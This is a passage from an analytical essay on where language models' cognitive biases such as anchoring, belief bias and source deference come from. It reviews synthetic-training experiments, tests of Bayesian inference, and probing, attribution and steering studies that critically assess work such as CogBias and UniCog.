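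None of this contradicts *Instructed to Bias*, because finetuning can strengthen a bias while the pretrained model influences its direction. After finetuning on Flan, for instance, T5 had a belief bias of 0.10 and OLMo had one of −0.23. But the swap doesn't establish that a disposition existed before finetuning, since the two pretrained models may have learned different things from the same instructions. If one did exist, some trace of it in the pretrained model should predict the later bias. The reported scores show no such trace for belief bias on valid arguments. Pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03, both slightly in the opposite direction from the bias after finetuning. A better way of questioning pretrained models might still find a trace.

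### What a pretrained model brings with it

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem a language model has to solve in terms of its training task, the distribution of its training text and its architecture. OLMo and T5 differ in all three. OLMo learned to predict the next token, while T5 learned to restore missing passages, and they were trained on different texts. OLMo processes text from left to right, while T5 has a separate component that reads the whole input in both directions. T5 is also larger. Any of these differences could explain why the two models respond differently to the same framing.

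Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are much more alike, but they also come from different companies with different data and training recipes. Cross-tuning therefore shows that part of the cause is in the pretrained model, but it doesn't identify a variable in the text. To identify one, researchers would have to train models in exactly the same way on corpora that differ only in that variable. This is affordable and realistic with small models. Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining one model on different corpora "costly and unrealistic", which may be true of models with billions of parameters.

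One explanation of anchoring, that models treat an anchor as evidence, could be tested by training models on two corpora with the same questions, answers, numbers and descriptions of sources. In the first, figures described as coming from a reference work are usually right, and figures described as random are not. In the second, the experimenter shuffles the descriptions, so each is as frequent as before but unrelated to accuracy. Models trained on either corpus could learn to anchor, because a number near a question is equally likely to be right in both. But the descriptions help predict which numbers are right only in the first corpus. If both sets of models favored reference-work figures over random ones to the same degree, the cause would have to be something other than the link between description and accuracy. The experiment would need several seeds per corpus, given how much seeds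 mattered for OLMo and T5.

The same method would work for stance. Shuffling paragraphs between documents would keep every paragraph in the corpus, but each document would no longer have the consistent attitude of a single writer. If carry-over from an essay depends on learning that writers are consistent, it should be much weaker in a model trained on the shuffled documents.

### Artificial text with known hidden concepts

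Xie and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, though on in-context learning rather than a cognitive bias. They generated the training text themselves, so they knew the latent variable behind every document. For each document they chose one of five concepts, which determined how a sequence of hidden states unfolded, and the hidden states produced the tokens. They trained the networks only on the tokens, about 10 million of them in 1,000 documents.

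Their theory explains why examples in a prompt should reveal the concept. Write z* for the concept that generated the examples and z for any other. After n examples, the weight of z relative to z* is

[p(z) / p(z*)] × exp(n × r)

where r is the average, per example, of ln[p(prompt | z) / p(prompt | z*)]. If the wrong concept makes each example half as probable, r is −0.69, and ten examples reduce its relative weight by a factor of about 1,000. In the weighted sum that predicts the next token, only the correct concept then matters.

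Prompts don't look like the training documents. In a biography, "German" might be followed by an occupation, but in a prompt that lists people and their nationalities it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". These joins between examples are improbable even under the correct concept, so they could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues prove that the most probable prediction still becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. The proof also assumes that the model is perfectly trained, that the prompt's concept occurred in training, and that the symbol separating the examples does not strongly favour another concept.

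The trained networks were imperfect but behaved much as the theory predicts, with accuracy rising as the examples became longer or more numerous. Xie and colleagues then changed the training text. Extra examples in the prompt no longer helped when all documents shared one concept, or when tokens were in random order, even though the random text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning also failed for concepts absent from training. So the ability depended on training documents with different but internally consistent hidden concepts, a kind of conclusion that cross-tuning can't provide.

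Architecture also mattered. On one version of the dataset, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) reached 60% accuracy with 4 layers, 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes tokens one at a time, reached 96%, even though it was slightly smaller than the smallest transformer. Models trained on the same text can differ greatly, which is another reason not to attribute the differences between OLMo and T5 to their data.

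### Whether the inference is Bayesian

In one of these experiments, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. GPT-3 is similarly sensitive to order. If the examples are independent draws from one source, their order contains no information about the source, so an ideal Bayesian would ignore the order.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned a related requirement into a test. For observations whose order doesn't matter, a Bayesian's prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one:

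p(next observation = x | data) = p(kth observation from now = x | data)

A Bayesian's predictions have the martingale property, which means that updating on imagined data doesn't change them on average, because imagined data can't provide new information. Suppose a biased coin has come up heads 15 times in 50 tosses, and all biases were equally probable beforehand. The probability of heads on the next toss is 16/52, or 30.8%. A Bayesian who imagines that toss and updates on it will put the probability of heads at 17/53 after imagining heads and 16/53 after imagining tails. Weighted by the probability of each imagined result, these average to 30.8%. A language model violates the property if its average prediction drifts as it continues its own list of tosses.

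Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models, though they used GPT-4 in only some of the experiments. After 50 simulated tosses, the models other than GPT-4 mostly passed when they generated 25 more. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With 100 numbers from a normal distribution, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as data accumulated. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to that rate.

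Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They have good evidence against exact Bayesian inference on this kind of data, but a model could fail their test and still infer something about the source of a text. Small errors add up as a model continues its own output. A model that goes wrong at 1% of steps will go wrong at least once in 63% of 100-step sequences. To allow for this, they concentrated on short sequences and looked for violations larger than a good approximation to Bayesian inference should produce.

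The test also applies only to a Bayesian who treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant, and a model trained on human text may not do so, because people who invent coin tosses tend to avoid long runs. If the model gives some probability to a person having made up the list, the recent tosses are informative and its predictions may legitimately drift. Failing the test therefore shows only that the model isn't combining Bayesian inference with the correct assumption that order doesn't matter. This is still a problem for anyone using a model to simulate patients in a trial, where the order really is irrelevant.

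Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns only the most probable answer after many examples, so a model could satisfy it with badly calibrated probabilities. Similarly, a real model could shift its answers in the direction predicted by the earlier calculations for anchors and essays without matching the predicted numbers. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests separately for each task whether a model's predictions before and after seeing examples fit Bayesian updating.

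### Training on memory tasks

A different experiment produced a human-like pattern without any human text. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Language models also use information in the middle of a long prompt less accurately, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested whether the kinds of recall that training requires could cause this effect.

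The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from random starting weights on 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position was equally important. In the running span task, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven nouns. It therefore needed the final noun in every trial, the seventh from the end in only one trial in seven, and earlier nouns in none.

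After training on free recall alone, the models recalled almost everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list. After training on running span alone, they were better at recalling the most recent nouns. Training on both tasks produced the U-shaped curve in the GPT-2 models. The Llama model still recalled nearly the whole list but tended to start from either end. A separate task, in which models filled in missing parts of a sequence of symbols, gave similar results.

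The pattern in these models comes from which positions the training tasks require them to retrieve. The models can't have copied it from people, because their training data contained no human recall. It also doesn't reflect a latent variable in the text, since the required positions are fully observable.

The dip in the middle looks more like the result of limited capacity than an optimal adaptation, as Salvatore and colleagues describe it. The combined task required every noun, so an ideal model would have no dip, and the larger Llama model largely avoided it. A network with limited capacity may simply learn best what training requires most often. The researchers also did not measure how often ordinary training text requires each kind of recall, so training demands remain only a possible explanation for the pattern in full-sized models.

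The architecture again changed the result. On free recall, another left-to-right network also favoured the beginning of the list, while T5 was about equally likely to start anywhere. Salvatore and colleagues trace the early preference partly to attention sinks, initial tokens that draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention. When they disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks, the GPT-2 models lost the U-shaped curve, but performance on running span hardly changed. The T5 result complicates cross-tuning because it shows that a T5 model can lack a human-like pattern that left-to-right models, such as OLMo, acquire from the same data.

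### Frequency in the training text

McCoy and colleagues attribute many errors to how often tasks and word sequences appear in ordinary text, which is an even simpler explanation than a hidden concept. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks, and also when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has only one right answer and probability should be irrelevant.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53% when the correct output was improbable. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 appears much more often in text. The probability of the input mattered less than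 that of the output. GPT-4 also translated sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy, but into a rare form with only 23%. Both models are old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

Frequency of this kind could make a single answer look biased. For example, a model might choose a round number because round numbers are common. Frequency explains differences between matched prompts less well, because the model should favour a generally common answer in both. Saying that answers near 65 are especially common after a mention of 65 only describes the conditional probabilities the model has learned, which the latent-variable account is meant to explain.

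The two accounts also overlap. In Xie and colleagues' equation, p(z) is the prior probability of a concept, which is low for a rare task. A Bayesian would therefore need more examples to recognise a rare cipher than a common one. The effect of output probability is harder to reconcile with ideal inference, because once the cipher is known, only one message is correct. This effect suggests that the model's computation is approximate and that the model produces common phrases where the computation falls short.

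Training models on corpora with shuffled source descriptions could separate the accounts, since shuffling would preserve the overall frequency of every word and number. If McCoy and colleagues' factors were enough to explain anchoring, shuffling should make little difference to source selectivity. McCoy and colleagues did not vary the training data, and they left instruction tuning for later work, reasoning that next-word prediction makes up far more of training. The results for loss aversion and negativity bias suggest that finetuning can't always be left out.

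### Whether models check their sources

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that the common explanation for a model's biases, that it copies human language, is partly true but explains very little. In their view, it amounts to saying that biased inputs lead to biased outputs. It doesn't predict which biases will appear, or explain why they persist across models or why models should have biases that people lack. The memory-task results support them on one point, because a human-like pattern can arise with no human behaviour to copy.

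Their alternative comes from research on people. Metacognitive myopia means using the available information accurately while neglecting where it came from and whether it is valid. On this view, a language model is a very good statistical learner that lacks two further processes: monitoring, which would detect unreliable information, and control, which would correct for it. Scholten and colleagues derive five symptoms:

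- absorbing invalid information
- giving weight to repeated information
- neglecting base rates
- deciding by frequency
- drawing the wrong conclusions from grouped data, for example by applying a pattern found in a whole population to its subgroups

They consider the first three well documented and the last two exploratory, and they don't claim to explain every bias.

This explanation is more specific than copying, but a fully myopic model would treat all sources alike, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were quite selective about sources in Jhang's experiment. A weaker version could still be true, because both models used the "reliable" label but apparently did not check the figure against their existing knowledge.

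The framework is hard to refute as it stands. Scholten and colleagues allow architecture, training data and finetuning to change how strongly a symptom appears in a model, so a model without the symptom is not necessarily evidence against the framework. They also assume that models lack monitoring and control, and testing this would be more convincing.

Repeated information offers a good test case. If one report makes a claim three times as probable as its denial, a second, independent report raises the ratio to nine, but a copy of the first leaves it at three. An experimenter could train small models on two corpora with the same amount of repetition. In the first, repeated claims would come from independent witnesses and would be true more often than claims made once. In the second, the repetitions would be copies, unrelated to whether the claim was true. If models trained on the second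 corpus still gave extra weight to repeated claims, that would support metacognitive myopia. If only models trained on the first did so, they would have learned when repetition is evidence.

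## Looking for the variable inside the model

A model's answers may not show whether it estimates a source's reliability or just follows the label, even if it was trained on a carefully designed corpus. In open models, however, researchers can also record and alter the model's internal activity between the prompt and the answer.

If a latent variable explains a bias, researchers should be able to read its value from the model's internal activity. The value should differ between treatment and control prompts in the expected direction. For anchoring, it should be higher when a number comes from a reference work than when it comes from a random generator. Changing the value should also change the bias, while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact.

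### Probes, attribution and steering

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The activation passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. A direction v is a list with the same number of entries, scaled to have length 1, and the dot product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along v.

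A linear probe is a simple classifier used to find a direction in the model's activations that predicts a label. The researcher records activations for many labelled prompts, fits the probe to some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a question mentions a roulette wheel or a slot machine, even if that made no difference to the model's answer.

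Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the prompt or network contributes to an output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one piece of internal activity from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second output moves towards the first. This can show which parts of the network carry a difference between the prompts, but not what the activity there represents.

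Activation steering changes the activity along a chosen direction. There are two common ways to do it:

h′ = h − αv

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The first subtracts a fixed amount α, and the second removes everything along v. Suppose the treatment prompt has a value of 5 along v and the control prompt has 1. Subtracting 3 gives 2 and −2, which are still 4 apart, whereas removal sets both to 0. Removal therefore tests more directly whether the difference between the prompts causes the difference in the answers. Both methods need a comparison with other directions, because a strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a model.

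### What the CogBias probes detected

*CogBias* applied probes and steering to four families of bias. The judgement family uses tests by Malberg and colleagues. The information-processing family tests whether the order of two texts affects which one a model prefers, the social family covers stereotypes, and the response family covers the preference for the first option. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were all biased to some degree. For example, they chose the first option in 77–79% of cases, compared with about 37% expected by chance. *CogBias* then examined the internal activity of the two open models, Llama and Qwen.

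The researchers' first probes distinguished biased from control prompts with over 99% accuracy, but the control prompts also contained an instruction to think carefully. The probes were almost perfectly accurate even in the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to process meaning. The researchers concluded that the probes had detected only the instruction.

They therefore gave each version a short paragraph of guidance. For the judgement family, one paragraph recommended relying on similar past cases and the other warned against it. Average accuracy was still 97.8%, ranging from 93.9% for social biases to 99.8% for judgement. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

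But the two paragraphs are still worded differently, so the probes may have learned to tell a recommendation from a warning. The 99.8% is an average over 80 layers, so accuracy must have been above 85% in every layer, including the first. By the researchers' own reasoning about the earlier probes, that suggests a difference in wording. The response-bias probe also failed to distinguish the two conditions while Llama was writing its answers (0.52, where 0.5 is chance), although it did better in Qwen (0.86).

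Another problem is that the labels record which guidance the prompt contained, not whether the model gave a biased answer. A better test would keep the guidance the same and measure whether the probe can predict which answers will be biased, including on wordings that were not in its training data. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) tested its probes on unfamiliar ways of framing a message, and they stayed above chance.

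### Steering and random directions

To steer the model, *CogBias* calculated the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of guidance and subtracted it as the model produced its answers. With the best settings, the bias score fell by 26–32%. *CogBias* then repeated the experiment with 100 random directions at a strength of α = 1.5. The table shows the average fall in the share of biased answers.

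| Family | Llama, learned direction | Llama, random directions | Qwen, learned direction | Qwen, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.123 |
| Information processing | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Social | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Response | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.122 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three cases. A direction learned from one family also worked about as well on the other families. This table doesn't support the paper's claim that the learned directions have a systematic advantage. The simplest interpretation is that disturbing the models reduced the measured bias, whatever the direction.

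This is plausible because an answer in the judgement family counts as biased if it differs from the answer to the control prompt, so a model too disrupted to respond to either prompt could appear unbiased. In an early trial with very easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 or more.

The researchers later measured how steering affected performance on 25 standard benchmarks. At a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by 5–9%, Llama lost less than one percentage point on average. Its larger bias reductions required strengths between 1.6 and 3.0, so these results don't show that those reductions were harmless. Llama's scores on some benchmarks were also too low before steering for much of a loss to register. It scored 0.5% and 3% on two tests with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%, which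 suggests a fault in the set-up. Qwen lost 19.0 points with the judgement direction and 10.8 with the information-processing direction, both at strengths of about 2. With the other two directions, at a strength of 0.1, it lost about one point or less.

These results also weaken the suggestion that the four families fall into two groups with different mechanisms. The grouping is based partly on how strongly the researchers had to steer each family. If random directions work about as well, the required strength may only measure how easily a model's answers to that type of question can be disturbed.

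A probe trained on one model performed at chance on the other, and the average cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.01, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. These results are weak evidence about whether the models share a variable, because training starts from random parameters, so the same position in two models' activation vectors has no common meaning. A fair comparison would first use unrelated text to learn how one model's activations correspond to the other's.

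### Tracing an anchor through the prompt

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo used attribution to study the prompt. He divided each anchoring prompt into the scene (such as a spinner stopping), the number, the comparison question and the final question. He then measured how much the number contributed to the probability of each answer from 0% to 100%. The measure, called a Banzhaf value, is

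β = (1/8) × Σ [ln P(answer | S and the number) − ln P(answer | S)]

where S is one of the eight combinations of the other three parts, including none of them. The calculation blanks out the missing parts and averages the effect of adding the number.

Higher anchors usually raised the six models' estimates, but they did not always increase the number's contribution. In GPT-Neo-125M, the contribution frequently fell as the estimate rose. Valencia-Clavijo interprets this as a mismatch between behaviour and attribution, but it could result from averaging β over all 101 answers. If a high anchor added 1 to the log-probability of every answer above 50% and subtracted 1 from every answer below it, the estimate would rise but the average contribution would be zero. The average could even fall if the number made the model less likely to answer with a percentage at all, which wouldn't affect the relative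 probabilities of the percentages.

The same calculations could help test whether a model takes account of the number's source. If it does, the number's contribution should depend on whether the prompt includes the scene and on the source the scene describes. Averaging over the eight combinations hides that dependence. Valencia-Clavijo's scenes described only random or unexplained numbers, so the test would also need scenes with reliable sources. He does not claim that his method identifies an internal mechanism.

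### Tracing an anchor through the network

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, which introduced the SynAnchors dataset, looked for anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers chose ten questions on which the model had shown the effect. They ran each prompt normally, then added noise to important tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the normal activity of one token at one layer. The importance of that activity is

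D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large value means that restoring the activity brought the answer much closer to normal.

The anchor tokens mattered only before the middle layers and were generally no more important than the subject of the question. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in early layers. But a token in the prompt can affect the answer only if attention carries its information to later tokens. Once that has happened, restoring the original token has little effect, as would be true for any fact in the prompt. The result may therefore show when information about the number moves to later tokens, but little about which layers determine how much it affects the answer.

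The experiment also measured everything the answer depended on, when only the shift caused by the number was of interest. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* used a cleaner contrast. Each of its 100 questions came with nine possible answers and a sentence about a slot machine showing a number. In the control version, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the number. The researchers measured

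m = score of the correct answer − score of the answer matching the anchor

using the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. They estimated how much each component, and each connection between components, contributed to the change in m. To check the estimates, they kept the highest-ranked parts as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with activity from the anchored run. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, connections recovered 92–97% of the difference in m, compared with 60–71% for whole components.

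The important connections were in the middle and later layers of two Qwen models, but earlier in two Llama models. The early location in SynAnchors may therefore be specific to Llama. Each model used nearly the same layers for low and high anchors, so it probably handles both in much the same way. This could happen if the model weighed every number by the reliability of its source, or if it had a fixed pull towards any number. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because all the numbers came from a slot machine. Changing the source while keeping the number the same would isolate the connections that matter for reliability.

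### What ties a fitted variable to its name

In *UniCog*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) started with a latent-variable model instead of a particular bias. They assumed that a hidden list of numbers, Z, generates each sentence of a model's solution to a maths problem. Z has 14,336 entries, at most 512 of which can be active. Using about 860,000 worked solutions, they trained one small network to estimate Z from a sentence and a second network to reproduce the sentence from Z. They then analysed solutions from six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

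UniCog describes Z as encoding the models' internal activity but estimates it from the text the models wrote. It justifies this by arguing that the second network reproduces the text closely, so its activity can stand in for the original model's. But two networks can produce the same sentence through different internal activity. UniCog therefore offers a compact description of the written solutions, and any link to the activity that produced them is an assumption.

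The names come from the test problems. Liu and colleagues used maths problems that had been rewritten, for example to leave out a necessary condition or to give the answer and ask for a starting value. They treated each type of rewriting as requiring its own cognitive ability, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Any two types shared 82–97% of their active entries, and the remaining entries identified the type with a precision of 0.72. Wording might explain much of that precision, because solutions to problems with a missing condition will often mention that something is missing.

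UniCog can still help choose among several answers to the same problem. Its entries tended to be more strongly active in wrong solutions. When Liu and colleagues used this to choose among GPT-4o's answers, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 46.0% to 53.5%, compared with 49.2% for a simple majority vote and 50.6% for favouring longer answers. But a variable can predict errors without being the ability it is named after. The name "backward reasoning", for example, would be supported if the entry were active in quite different tasks that require backward reasoning, and if changing the entry in the original model affected those tasks more than others.

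### A direction learned from unrelated text

A stronger test of the reliability explanation would use a direction learned from text unrelated to anchoring. The researcher could write passages in which a speaker's claims turn out to be right or wrong, without numbers or words such as "reliable", and find the direction that separates the two. The researcher would then keep that direction fixed and measure the model's activations along it while the model answers anchoring questions. If the explanation is right, the values should be higher for reliable sources than for random ones. Among prompts with the same description of the source, they should also predict which answers move furthest towards the number.

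The next step would be to steer the model by changing the variable's value. In the earlier example, the anchoring index was 0.8 for a reliable source and 0 for a random one. Setting the variable for a random source to the value typical of a reliable one should raise the index towards 0.8, and the reverse change should lower the index for a reliable source towards 0. Steering by the same amount in random directions should have much less effect. Answers to questions without an anchor should stay the same, because there is no source for the variable to describe.

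A similar experiment could test stance carry-over. The researcher could learn a direction for a writer's approval from book reviews, then measure its value after the essays about Putin. If the model infers the writer's view, the value should be higher after a favourable essay when the writer chose to write it than when the writer had no choice. Setting the value equal in both conditions should then remove the additional shift in the ratings.

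No one appears to have published either experiment as of October 2026. The closest work, *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026), studied how models respond when a source endorses a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, a note attributing the wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45–88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and a verified source the most.

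They then learned one direction from notes that cited a source and another from notes in which the user claimed to be an expert. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. Removing a third direction, for the model's assistant persona, had almost no effect on either. This is much better evidence of a specific effect than the steering in *CogBias*, where random directions did about as well.

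It is still unclear what the source direction represents. Kumar and Chopra calculated it by comparing prompts with and without the note, so removing it may largely erase the trace of the note. In a related experiment, they learned a broader "authority" direction from notes endorsing both correct and wrong answers. Adding it to prompts that cited no source changed 16–59% of correct answers to wrong ones in four of the five open models. A variable for a source's reliability should have little effect when there is no source, so the direction may include something else, such as a tendency to abandon the first answer.

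The authority direction carried over from trivia to questions about everyday physical tasks, though the new task also involved endorsed answers. Removing the direction caused no detectable loss on two standard benchmarks, but a loss of a few percentage points could go undetected in samples of 300 and 200 questions.

The anchoring version also needs an open model that responds differently to different sources. Jhang found clear source selectivity only in commercial models, whose internal activity outside researchers can't examine. The open models that Kumar and Chopra tested might work, since most responded strongly to the description of a source.

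Failing to find the direction would be hard to interpret, because a model may represent reliability differently from question to question. Kumar and Chopra cite a study by Joswin and colleagues on medical questions, in which activation differences specific to each question reproduced many of the changed answers, but a direction averaged over the questions had little effect.
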